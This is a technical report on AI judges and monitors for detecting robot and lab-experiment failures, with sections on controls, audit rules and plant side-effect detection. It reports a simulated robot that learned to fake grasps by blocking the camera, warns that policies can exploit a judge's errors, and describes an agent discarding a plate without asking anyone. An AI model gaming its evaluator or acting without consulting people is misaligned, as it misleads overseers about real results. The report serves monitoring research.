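AHA's perfect score on yes-or-no questions in a second simulator was a poor guide to its performance on a real robot. The model answered only 70% correctly on new tasks in the original simulator and 64% on recordings of a real robot arm. GPT-4o, a leading general model at the time, scored 57% on the real recordings after seeing five examples.

*LabRobFail*, from July 2026, applies the same idea to simulated chemistry laboratories. Its software injects failures at three levels. It can add errors to the arm's path or corrupt a gripper command, change physical properties such as friction and viscosity, or alter the procedure by skipping a step or substituting a reagent. This produced more than 20,000 runs with 11 types of failure. Many of the runs are paired, one successful and one failed under identical conditions, so a judge can't do well just by recognizing the scene.

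The team then trained an open vision-language model on this data. Its accuracy fell as the test moved away from the training conditions.

| Test setting | Success or failure judged correctly | Moment of failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and scenes | 90.8% | 77.2% |
| New scenes | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| New objects | 79.2% | 60.2% |
| New objects and new scenes | 71.0% | 41.4% |

The same model without the special training scored 59.5% in the familiar setting and 62.8% when both objects and scenes were new, so the benefit of training shrank from 31 percentage points to 8. All the training data were synthetic, so a real laboratory would be a further change from the training conditions.

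### Foresight and its alarm threshold

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses long tasks, where the meaning of an image depends on what came before. A toy on the table is normal before the robot tries to lift it but a sign of failure afterwards. Each time the policy plans a new group of movements, a world model uses those movements and recent images to predict a compact description of what should follow. A second network uses all the predictions so far to produce a failure score between 0 and 1. It learns only from whether each complete run succeeded, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

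The score needs a threshold, which comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets limits by ranking past examples. Zhang and colleagues set aside successful runs that the scoring network has not trained on. At each step t they calculate the average score μₜ and its typical spread σₜ, because even successful runs score higher at some stages than at others. They then find the most extreme moment of each run,

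R = the largest value of (sₜ − μₜ) / σₜ,

where sₜ is that run's score at step t. Next they choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and find the value q that only a share α of the runs exceed. In use, the alarm sounds at the first step where

sₜ ≥ μₜ + qσₜ.

Suppose an engineer has 99 of these runs, accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, and sets q to the 95th value of R in ascending order. A new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 5% chance of landing above q and causing a false alarm. (Strictly, μₜ and σₜ should come from different runs from those being ranked.)

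This guarantee covers only successful runs. It doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures, and even a monitor that produced random scores could satisfy it. With n runs, the guaranteed rate can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). For Foresight's shortest simulated tasks, the team's data split leaves about 25 successful runs for this purpose, enough to guarantee a rate of about 4% but not the 2% they selected. The team also chose α by trying 15 values and keeping the one with the best balanced accuracy, so the reported results are for a tuned monitor, not one whose false-alarm rate was fixed in advance.

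In simulation, Foresight's balanced accuracy was 94% on the shortest tasks, 80% on longer ones such as stacking six cubes, and 78% on household jobs averaging more than 8,500 steps. The best competing methods scored 88%, 77% and 64%. On real robots, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a failed run gets a higher peak score than a successful one, which would be 50% by guessing. The results were 93%, 87% and 79% for three policies on a small arm, and 89% for a fourth on a larger arm. A simpler method did slightly better than Foresight on the third policy. The tests were small, with 120 runs for each of the first three policies and 44 for the fourth.

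### When conditions change

The ranking argument holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. A new lamp could raise the scores of good and bad runs alike, so that far more than 5% of the good ones trigger an alarm. It could also lower every score, so that failures go undetected.

Changing the robot's policy can also make a monitor less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on one policy's runs and tested it on a second policy, balanced accuracy was 82%. When they trained it on the second and tested it on the first, balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing. They suggest that under the first policy, the robot sometimes misses a toy, picks up another and then returns for the one it missed. A monitor that has never seen such a recovery may treat it as a failure.

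Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to make a monitor more robust by varying the runs used to train and calibrate it. They added clutter and unfamiliar objects, rearranged the scene and reworded the instructions. They then tested the monitor on a real arm using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. For one policy, the varied runs raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of them failed. For another policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. These comparisons slightly understate the monitor's performance, since its scores are averaged over false-alarm settings from 10% to 90%, and few owners would use the extremes.

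Varied runs make the calibration data more like the conditions in use, but they don't restore the exact guarantee. An owner who changes the camera, lighting, gripper or policy should collect new successful runs and set the threshold again.

### The strongest results on real robots

Chen's October 2026 comparison includes some of the most capable recent models. Some of the robot attempts in it use the SO-101, a cheap arm that also appears in RoboJev's training data. The others come from combinations of laboratory, robot and camera view that were missing from RoboJev's robot-specific training.

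| Judge | Balanced accuracy, familiar robot (268 attempts) | Balanced accuracy, unfamiliar settings (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Every judge in the table did much worse in unfamiliar settings. The table doesn't show which model is best at the task, because the last three received only four frames. Training on 52,598 robot attempts helped RoboJev on the familiar arm but not elsewhere. Chen looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev, so its results may be slightly optimistic.

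*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a larger comparison from September, tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 collections, 12 of them recorded on real robots. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77% balanced accuracy. This is close to Chen's results for unfamiliar settings, although Gemini 3 Flash is older than the models Chen tested.

All five judges built to detect robot failures scored below the general models they came from. One, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but it called nearly every attempt a failure, and about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures. A buyer should therefore ask for a judge's accuracy on successes and failures separately, measured on the buyer's own robot.

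### A job with 200 steps

Even a judge as good as RoboJev is on a familiar robot would interrupt a long job many times. Suppose a judge checks every step of a 200-step job in which 2% of steps fail. If it catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good steps, it will on average flag about four real failures and raise about ten false alarms.

On average, four of a job's 200 steps fail. The judge catches 3.8 of them and misses 0.2, so about 18% of jobs contain at least one undetected failure. It also stops 9.8 of the 196 good steps, which means only 28% of its 13.6 alarms are real.

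| Performance of the judge | Failures missed | Good steps stopped | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, false alarms on 5% | 0.2 | 9.8 | 28% |
| Catches 95%, false alarms on 1% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 66% |
| Catches 78%, false alarms on 22% | 0.9 | 43 | 7% |

Most alarms are false because good steps outnumber failures by 49 to 1. The last row is roughly what to expect in an unfamiliar laboratory if the judge recognizes successes and failures equally well. With 43 needless stops in a job, people would soon start dismissing alarms.

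If the monitor starts afresh at each step, a conformal threshold with α set to 5% guarantees an error rate of at most 5% for each step, but not for the whole job.

### Hidden contact and clear liquids

Contact is the hardest thing to judge from camera images. On FailBench's assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no judge exceeded 60%. The gap that shows a part isn't seated may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Extra cameras don't necessarily help. In one attempt to pick up grapes, the grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other views showed them still on the table. The judge received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded.

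Navasardyan and colleagues tried cropping the images to the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. A model chose the region without knowing the outcome, and the judge saw only that region. Cropping raised average balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and on the assembly tasks it raised the score only from 57% to 59%. A force sensor would address the problem more directly because it can detect the resistance when a part seats or a cap tightens. Some of the collections include force or sound recordings, but the judges received only images and instructions, so FailBench doesn't show how much such signals would help.

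Clear liquids are also hard to judge from images. Water in a glass beaker may show up only as a faint line, and a depth camera can measure the wall behind the glass instead of the glass itself. *LabRobFail* includes failures caused by transparent glassware and reflective liquids. It reports that a model's accuracy at finding the moment of failure fell by 17 points when only the language part was trained and the image-reading part was left unchanged. This suggests that ordinary image training prepares a model poorly for glassware, although the evidence comes from simulation. A balance can measure how much liquid arrived without a camera.

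Video does not always show clearly whether a robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public robot recordings, and that person marked 65 as unclear. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on this collection covers only the other 135. Navasardyan and colleagues informally inspected some of one model's reasoning and found that it often mentioned an ambiguity, but the model still classified the task as a success. In one case, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. They did not measure how often such errors occurred.

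An owner can reduce guessing on unclear clips by treating mid-range probabilities as "unknown" and sending those cases to another sensor or a person. The cut-offs need to be tested locally, because the average gap between RoboJev's predicted probability and the actual success rate was 3 points on the familiar robot but 15 in unfamiliar settings.

### Judges that share the robot's mistakes

If the same model chooses the bottle and then judges whether it was the right one, misreading the label can cause it both to pick the wrong bottle and to accept it as correct. A monitor that reads the policy's hidden state has a similar weakness, because that state may look normal even when the policy has misidentified an object.

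Using a different model helps, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In FailBench, the two best judges were each wrong on about a quarter of the attempts. With independent errors, both would be wrong on about 6% of attempts, but the overlap that Navasardyan and colleagues report implies roughly 11%. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 78%, against 76% for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly, the majority vote scored only 55%.

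Judges can also inherit each other's errors through training. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled about a fifth of RoboJev's training attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 vetoed some of those labels. If a laboratory used RoboJev to double-check one of these models, the check would be less independent than the different names suggest. A sensor that doesn't use images provides a more independent check.

A judge can become less reliable when its verdict serves as a training reward, because the policy may learn to look successful without completing the task. In 2017, OpenAI used feedback from people who watched short videos to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which only looked like a grasp. Chen warns that a policy could exploit RoboJev's errors in a similar way, but hasn't yet measured what happens when a policy trains on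 its verdicts.

Retrying can cause the same problem without any training. Suppose a robot succeeds on one attempt in ten, and its judge correctly classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. For every 100 attempts, the judge accepts about 8 successes and 21 failures. If the robot keeps trying until the judge accepts an attempt, it will stop on a failure 73% of the time. Limiting retries reduces the number of false accepts, as does a final check with an instrument that was not used in training or in deciding whether to retry.

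### Spotting a failure and repairing it

Detection accuracy is a poor guide to how many tasks a robot will finish, because the policy must still be able to do the task after the judge detects a failure. The judge in *LabRobFail* classified about 91% of outcomes correctly in familiar settings. The paper used it to supervise two robot policies and send them corrections, testing eight combinations of policy and task with 25 attempts each. Total successes rose from 82 to 100 out of 200, so half the attempts still failed. All eight combinations improved, by 4 to 16 percentage points, though a 4-point gain is only one extra success in 25. Closing the drying oven remained especially hard, with successes rising from three to five.

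Duan and colleagues report that task success was 21 points higher on average when AHA supplied the feedback instead of a GPT-4 model. That average combines three different uses. The gain was 22 points when AHA helped write rewards for training robots, 37 when it helped revise plans, and 5 when it checked whether each step was complete before the robot moved on. The last use is the closest to supervising a laboratory job.

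## Telling a failed experiment from a valid negative result

Even when a robot completes every step, the experiment may produce no signal. Suppose a laboratory is testing whether a new compound switches on a gene, using cells that glow when the gene is active. The robot adds the compound, a plate reader measures the light, and the wells stay dark. The compound may not work, or the pipette may have delivered air, the cells may have died overnight, or the reader's detector may have failed. If the compound doesn't work, the laboratory should drop it. If something else went wrong, it should fix the problem and repeat the experiment.

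A success flag can't distinguish a failed experiment from a valid negative result because it shows only that the equipment finished. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes completing an action from running a valid experiment. A spectrometer, for example, can return data from the wrong target. To tell the two cases apart, the laboratory needs extra measurements whose expected results differ between them.

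### What each control can rule out

A blank well receives everything except the compound. If it glows, the light comes from contamination or background, which may also cause the light in the test wells. Blanks also show how much the readings vary without the compound.

A positive control well receives a substance already known to switch on the gene. If that well is dark too, the dark test wells can't be used to judge the new compound. A very strong control may still glow after the cells have lost most of their sensitivity. A second, weaker control, with an effect close to the smallest that matters, is better at detecting that loss. Neither control shows that the robot delivered the new compound, which comes from a different tube.

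Weighing can show that, since a 10 µL dose of a watery liquid adds about 10 mg, but weighing hundreds of wells one at a time is slow. Harvey Mudd College's *Precision Multisample Analytical Balance* (2025) describes a student prototype that weighs up to eight samples dispensed at the same time, built to automate volume checks on a pipetting robot.

A calibration reference contains a known amount of whatever the instrument measures. In qPCR, which doubles DNA in each cycle, a tenfold dilution should delay the signal by about 3.3 cycles, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10. Gatins's *eDNA qPCR Protocol (BSB)* therefore requires a slope between −3.3 and −3.5 cycles per tenfold increase in known DNA. The points must also lie close to a straight line, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.995.

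Repeating a measurement is useful only if it repeats the step in doubt. Reading the same plate again can reveal an erratic plate reader but not a bad preparation. Preparing a new plate tests the preparation, but it wastes material if the reader only needed calibrating. If the new plate is filled from the same bottle, any fault in the bottle's contents will affect it too.

Xu and colleagues warn that errors can cancel out. If a robot delivers 10% too little and the measuring instrument reads 10% too high, the result looks almost right, and every repeat on the same equipment will give a similar result. Weighing the dose and measuring a reference would expose both errors. A different measuring method can also help if it doesn't depend on the same doubtful preparation.

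### A plate with no signal

The laboratory tests the compound at six doses, each twice the one before. For each dose the robot adds 10 µL from a separate diluted stock. Before the run, the laboratory writes down four rules:

- The positive control must reach at least 800 units of light.
- Each delivery must weigh within 5% of 10 mg.
- A dose is active if its reading exceeds the baseline by more than three times the typical deviation of the blanks.
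- The compound is active if both of the two highest doses are active, so that one stray well can't decide the result.

The third rule follows a convention from ToxCast, a US government programme that screens chemicals for biological effects. According to *tcplfit2*, the guide to a software package that fits such curves, ToxCast usually sets its cutoff at three times the median absolute deviation around the baseline. Here the blanks have a median of 100 units and typically differ from it by 3, so the cutoff is 100 + 3 × 3 = 109 units.

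| Dose (µM) | 3.1 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (units) | 98 | 103 | 100 | 97 | 104 | 101 |

No dose is active, but the verdict on the compound depends on the other measurements.

| Positive control | Weight added to each test well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 10.0 mg | Valid negative |
| 1,000 units | 0.2 mg | Execution failure |
| 115 units | 10.0 mg | Inconclusive |

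In the last case, either the cells or the reader could be at fault. Measuring a reference light source with the reader would show which. If the reader is at fault, the plate might still give usable data in a working one.

Even the valid negative shows only that the compound caused no effect above the cutoff at up to 100 µM in these cells. That conclusion would be wrong if the compound had broken down in its bottle, because the robot would then have delivered the correct weight of a different substance. Detecting this requires a chemical analysis of the stock.

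### Five outcomes under a rule fixed in advance

These verdicts come from a framework that Xu and colleagues propose. It gives every trial one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Valid positive | Preparation and measurement passed, and the effect is present | Learning about the compound |
| Valid negative | Preparation and measurement passed, and the effect is absent | Learning about the compound |
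| Censored | The trial is valid, but the result is known only to lie within a range | Learning about the compound, as a range |
| Inconclusive | The evidence can't support an interpretation | Deciding what to check next |
| Execution failure | The intended experiment never took place | Learning how reliable the equipment is |

An audit rule scores each trial between 0 and 1 based on its sensor readings and records, and accepts the trial if the score reaches a threshold. The first three outcomes count as accepted, and the other two don't but stay in the history.

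The right label depends on the question. If the question is whether the compound works at 100 µM, the dark plate is a valid negative. If the question is what dose produces half the maximum effect, the protocol could treat the same plate as censored, meaning that the result is complete but shows only that any such dose must be above 100 µM.

The laboratory has to set the rule for calling a run failed before it sees the results. Almost every run has some small irregularity, such as a bubble or a slightly warm incubator, so anyone who dislikes a result can usually find a reason to reject it.

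Xu and colleagues let the audit rule use the laboratory's current scientific beliefs as well as the evidence from the trial. This could help catch absurd readings, but a rule that rejects results for being surprising will also reject real discoveries, and so appear to confirm the laboratory's existing beliefs. It's safer to base acceptance on controls, weights and references wherever possible.

The audit can also be wrong, so Xu and colleagues recommend testing it with deliberate faults, where the correct answer is known. The laboratory could secretly run 20 plates with an empty compound tube and count how many the rule accepts. Accepting none would be encouraging, but a rule that wrongly accepts 14% of such plates would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 20.

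### Learning from the wrong dose

Software that chooses the next experiment needs the dose that reached the cells. Xu and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that, when told to deliver 200 µL, is equally likely to deliver 200 or 188 µL. The reaction works only at 200 µL. A model trained on the commands learns that a 200 µL dose works half the time. That is accurate for this robot, but it makes a delivery problem look like unpredictable chemistry and won't hold for a robot with different errors. If the laboratory weighs each delivery, the model can learn that the reaction works at 200 µL and fails at 188 µL.

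The damage is greater when the error affects some compounds more than others. Suppose compound A is stronger, reaching half its maximum effect at 50 µM, while compound B needs 70 µM. A comes in a thick liquid, and the pipette delivers only 60% of the commanded amount. A then appears to need 83 µM, so the software picks B and tests variants of the weaker compound in the next round. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the pipette under-delivers A each time.

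Errors like this are realistic. Xu and colleagues report that common air-displacement pipettes become inaccurate with liquids above 100 centipoise, about a hundred times the viscosity of water. In one set of experiments, software that adjusted how fast the pipettes drew up and released liquid brought the error within 5% for liquids of up to 1,275 centipoise. That result applies only to the pipettes and liquids tested.

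### Dropping the failures

Throwing away failed runs looks like good housekeeping, but it biases the results if a run's chance of being kept depends on its outcome:

P(active, given that the run was kept) = P(kept, given active) × P(active) / P(kept).

A laboratory can overstate its success rate by discarding too many flat curves as robot errors, even if every measurement it keeps is correct. Suppose 20 of 100 compounds are active. The laboratory keeps 95% of the active runs because their strong curves look convincing, but only 70% of the inactive runs because their flat curves look like errors. That leaves 19 active and 56 inactive runs, which raises the apparent success rate from 20% to about 25%.

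Recording each failure as "no effect" causes a different error. Suppose half of all thick liquids contain an active compound, but the robot fails to deliver half of the thick liquids, so only a quarter appear active. The software then learns to avoid thick liquids, even though the laboratory should have fixed the delivery problem by changing the pipette.

Recording every attempt and its outcome avoids both errors, as long as the analysis treats the outcomes differently. Xu and colleagues also suggest auditing a separate sample of trials, chosen without using the software's acceptance rule. In the example, a person could re-examine ten randomly chosen runs, including rejected ones, and might notice that the laboratory was rejecting valid flat curves. Reports should give the numbers of both attempted and valid trials.

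### Carnegie Mellon's discarded plate

An agent that rejects results because the curve fits poorly can confuse a failed experiment with a negative result. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes a Carnegie Mellon agent that ran a dilution series with a coloured dye in place of a drug. Readings saturated at high concentrations, and the fitted curve had an R² below 0.9. The agent judged the curve too poor to accept and discarded the plate without asking anyone. It then prepared a fresh plate with the top concentration cut from 200 to 100 µg/mL and accepted the result, which fitted well.

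This was probably the right decision for a dye. More dye should always give more colour, so a bad fit suggests a problem with the measurement, and using a lower range is a sensible fix for a saturated reader.

With a real drug, the same R² rule could reject every valid negative. R² compares the scatter around the fitted curve with the scatter around a flat line at the average. When a compound does nothing, the flat line describes the data well, and the fit can't improve on it much. The six readings in the worked example are all within 4% of the baseline, but a straight line fitted to them at evenly spaced doses has an R² of only 0.09. An agent with a 0.9 threshold would discard that plate and might keep rerunning the experiment until noise produced a slope. R² is a good test for a calibration series, as in Gatins's protocol, because researchers already know that a signal should be there.

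With a real drug, readings that level off at high doses are also ambiguous. The reader may have reached its limit, or the drug may have reached its maximum effect, which is often what the experiment is meant to measure. Halving the top dose could remove the plateau and leave the maximum effect unknown. To tell which happened, the agent could measure a reference that is brighter or darker than the plateau. If the reader registers the difference, it hasn't reached its limit.

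The agent also changed the plate and the concentration range together, so we can't tell which change improved the second fit. The first plate could not be read again because it had been discarded. Some of its lower-concentration wells may have been valid, and the audit could have labelled each well separately. That labelling would also need a rule fixed in advance, because an agent that can drop any well can make almost any curve fit.

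Anthropic reports that these experiments ran about three times faster than before. A speed comparison should include discarded plates as well as accepted ones, or an agent that wastes plates will look more efficient than it is.

### Evaporation at the edge of the plate

An experiment can also mislead when no single run has failed. Tetsuwan Scientific measured 300 types of transfer so that its software could predict how precisely a robot would pipette, but evaporation caused about a third of the variation in the data. The company used four liquids, according to noze.

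Wells at the edge are more exposed to the surrounding air, so they dry out faster than those in the middle. If an edge well loses 3 of its 100 µL before its volume is measured, the robot will appear to have dispensed 3% too little. Evaporation doesn't trigger an error code, and if the robot always fills the plate in the same order, repeating the run reproduces the pattern. The software could then misclassify sound transfers into edge wells as imprecise.

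*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* lists the company's corrections: using blanks, filling the wells to a constant volume beforehand, excluding bubbles and randomizing the order of dispensing. Random order doesn't stop evaporation, but it prevents the effect from coinciding with one type of transfer. Although evaporation in plates is a familiar problem, the size of the effect surprised the company. It spent most of the project's effort on designing the experiment rather than the model.

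The refined model predicted precision about 12% better than the manufacturer's datasheet. Tetsuwan reports that the model was better in 33 of 45 test sessions (p ≈ 0.003), while Anthropic reports 31 of 45 (p ≈ 0.001). Anthropic's figures are inconsistent, because 31 of 45 should give a p-value of about 0.016, or 0.008 for a one-sided test. Both counts favour the refined model, but the evidence is considerably weaker if the true count is 31.

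The five outcomes alone would not have revealed this problem, because an audit could correctly accept each dispense while the laboratory drew the wrong conclusion from all of them together. Blanks spread across the plate, including its edges, would have given an earlier warning.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

Misinterpreting a correct measurement can produce a false positive. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products. The paper reported that the robots had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

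The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning software proposed which crystals were present. An automated step called Rietveld refinement then adjusted a calculated pattern to match the measured one and estimated how much of each crystal the sample contained.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues (2024) reviewed the A-Lab's reported products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated refinement was not yet reliable. They also objected that the predicted compounds gave every element its own position in the crystal, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions at random. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were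 probably known disordered compounds.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, defended it by saying that the paper's aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He acknowledged that a person could refine the diffraction data better than the software had. His response supports the robotics more than the claim of novelty. The robots could have mixed and heated every powder correctly and still have produced a known material, and the disputed diffraction analysis was the step that was supposed to detect this.

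Xu and colleagues keep the outcome of a trial separate from the status of a scientific claim for this kind of reason. A diffraction pattern can be a valid measurement while the claim that the material is new remains open. They count a claim as independently confirmed only when it has fresh evidence and a test chosen in advance.

The choice of second method would have mattered here. Measuring which elements a product contains can reveal a missing ingredient, but it can't distinguish ordered from disordered versions of a compound, which contain the same elements in the same proportions. A useful check would be to look for the extra diffraction peaks that ordering often produces. If two of the elements scatter X-rays almost equally, those peaks may be too faint to see. The laboratory could then use neutrons, which often distinguish such elements better.

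## Detecting unintended side effects

An experiment can give a valid result while the equipment damages something that nobody was measuring. For example, the balance and the flow meter can both show that a 50 mL dose arrived while the reagent line keeps dripping onto the bench. A side effect is a change that the outcome specification neither asks for nor predicts. The specification's "must not change" row covers only the few quantities its author thought of. A check on the goal misses changes in other quantities because it reads only the instruments that measure the goal.

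### Comparing before and after

To find side effects, the software has to look more widely:

1. Record the state before acting, for long enough to show how much each reading normally wanders.
2. List the quantities that should stay constant.
3. Predict the changes that a successful action will cause.
4. Compare the readings afterwards with the list and the predictions.
5. Keep watching for delayed effects, for a period fixed in advance.

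For the dose, the comparison might look like this.

| Quantity | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the vessel | +50 g | +50 g |
| Weight of the reagent bottle | −50 g | −53 g |
| Liquid temperature | Dips by almost 3 °C, then returns to 80 °C | As predicted |
| Heater power | Rises for a few minutes, then returns | Stays 40 watts higher |
| Temperature of the vessel next door | None | −0.1 °C, within its usual wander |

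The dose passes its check, but 3 g of reagent left the bottle and never reached the vessel. The heater is also using extra power, which suggests that cold water is seeping through the closed cooling valve. The leak doesn't show up in the temperature because the controller adds heat to compensate.

The baseline needs several readings from before the action, so that it shows any existing trend. If a neighboring vessel was already cooling by 0.2 °C per minute before a dose, that trend accounts for a 2 °C fall over the next ten minutes. The baseline also has to be recent, since reagents age and room conditions change, as Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of self-driving laboratories.

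The slowest plausible effect determines how long to keep watching. A drip shows within the hour, but a seal softened by a reagent may not leak until the next day. By then the agent will have issued many more commands, so tracing the leak to the command that caused it will be difficult.

### Finding missing material with a mass balance

The bottle and the vessel form a small mass balance. For equipment that runs continuously, the same idea uses rates:

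missing = flow in − flow out − accumulation.

If 100 kg/h enters a unit, 97 kg/h leaves and 1 kg/h accumulates inside, 2 kg/h is missing. Whether that matters depends on the instruments. With standard uncertainties of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 kg/h, the uncertainty of the result is

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.77 kg/h,

so the gap is about 2.6 standard deviations. If nothing were missing, random error would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about once in 107 balances. With one balance an hour, that is every four or five days. The result justifies a closer look, but not an emergency stop.

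Averaging four hourly balances halves the random error and would make the same gap 5.2 standard deviations, but it doesn't help with a calibration error. A feed meter that reads 2% high would produce almost exactly this gap every hour with no leak. To tell a leak from a meter error, an operator could close the inlet and outlet for an hour, if the process allows it, and see whether the level falls.

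The balance has to use mass, because heating and chemical reactions change a liquid's volume. It also has to include every route out, because flow through an unmetered vent will look like a leak.

### Adding up small gaps

A slow leak may never produce one alarming balance. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects it by adding up gaps that keep leaning the same way. After each sample, the software calculates

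S = max(0, S + r − k)

and raises an alarm when S reaches h. Here r is the latest gap in standard deviations. The allowance k pulls S back towards zero when the gaps are only noise.

For example, eight hourly gaps might be 0.8, 1.5, 0.6, 1.9, 1.1, 0.4, 2.0 and 1.3 standard deviations. None reaches 3, the usual limit for a single reading. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, S goes through 0.3, 1.3, 1.4, 2.8, 3.4, 3.3 and 4.8, then triggers the alarm at 5.6 in the eighth hour. A steady gap of 2.6 standard deviations, as in the balance above, would trigger it in the third hour.

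JMP, a statistics package, gives the average number of samples before an alarm with these settings.

| True shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | Single readings, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 82 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |

The figures in the CUSUM column are for two sums used together, one to detect losses and one to detect gains. Using only the sum for losses would give a false alarm about every 930 samples.

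Bourazas (2026) explains in the university course *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the shift to be detected, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. By a standard approximation, lowering h to 4 shortens the delay for that shift to about 8 samples but produces a false alarm about every 170 samples. Raising h to 8 lengthens the delay to about 16 samples and makes false alarms roughly 20 times rarer than at h = 5.

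In the example plant, a leak of one standard deviation is 0.77 kg/h, so about 8 kg would escape before the alarm. Sampling more often would not easily fix this, because balances a minute apart share most of their errors, and the figures in the table apply to independent errors. Even with independent errors, a balance every minute would give about three false alarms a day.

A new side effect is most likely just after an agent acts, so the software can start S at h/2 instead of zero. According to SigmaXL, which sells a statistics add-in for Excel, this cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35 samples. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one every 430 samples.

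### The Texas City tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The tower overflowed, and the escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the events of that morning in detail.

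The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. Feed began to flow at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve shut, after a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full. Almost no liquid left the tower until 12:59 p.m.

| Time | Level on the operator's display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% of the span | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 30 m |
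| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 48 m |

The operator believed that the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range, which it did for more than three hours during the start-up. He also thought a falling level was normal while the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm had failed without anyone noticing, and the sight glass had been unreadable for years because of residue.

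Comparing inflow with outflow would have exposed the problem quickly. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was false, and probably nothing was leaving, but even these readings implied that 15,900 barrels a day, or about 105 cubic metres an hour, were accumulating there. That should raise the level in a tower about 3.8 metres wide by some 9 metres an hour, enough to cross the transmitter's whole span in ten minutes. The displayed level was falling instead, so the contradiction was detectable by about 10:20, three hours before the explosion.

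At first, the operator might have attributed the discrepancy to liquid leaving the tower to fill the pipes and heat exchangers, as normally happens during a start-up. He didn't know that the night shift had already filled them. But by 12:59, the same readings would have left about 300 cubic metres unaccounted for, which was half the volume of the tower and too much to explain this way.

Nobody saw this calculation because the control system didn't perform it and showed the inflow and outflow on separate screens. Investigators had found the same omission after a 1994 explosion at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales. Britain's safety regulator then recommended that control systems display a process overview and, where appropriate, a balance of inflow and outflow. Software can calculate this balance with a few lines of fixed code, as long as someone has listed which meters belong to which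 tower.

When the operator opened the outlet to correct the level, the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and had the side effect of warming the incoming feed. By 1:04 p.m. more liquid was leaving the tower than entering, so the mass inside was falling. But the liquid expanded as it got hotter, and its level kept rising until it overflowed ten minutes later. During those ten minutes, anyone relying on a mass balance alone would have had reason to think the situation was improving.

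### Abnormal combinations of normal readings

A mass balance tests one known relationship. A plant has many more that nobody has written down, such as how much flow a pump gives at each speed. Multivariate monitoring learns them from records of normal operation. The most common method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the main patterns in which the readings rise and fall together. It then calculates two numbers for each new sample:

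T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

Q = the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the values that the patterns predict.

Each t is the plant's position along one pattern, and λ is how much that position normally varies. T² is large when the plant moves unusually far along these patterns, and Q is large when readings stop moving together as they normally do.

For example, a pump's speed and flow might have a correlation of 0.95. PCA would keep one pattern, in which both rise together. The readings below are in standard deviations from normal.

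| Pump speed | Flow | T² (normal average 1) | Q (normal average 0.05) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 4.1 | 0 | Busy, but not unusual |
| +4 | +4 | 16.4 | 0 | Pump running far too fast |
| +2 | −2 | 0 | 8 | Clog, leak or faulty meter |

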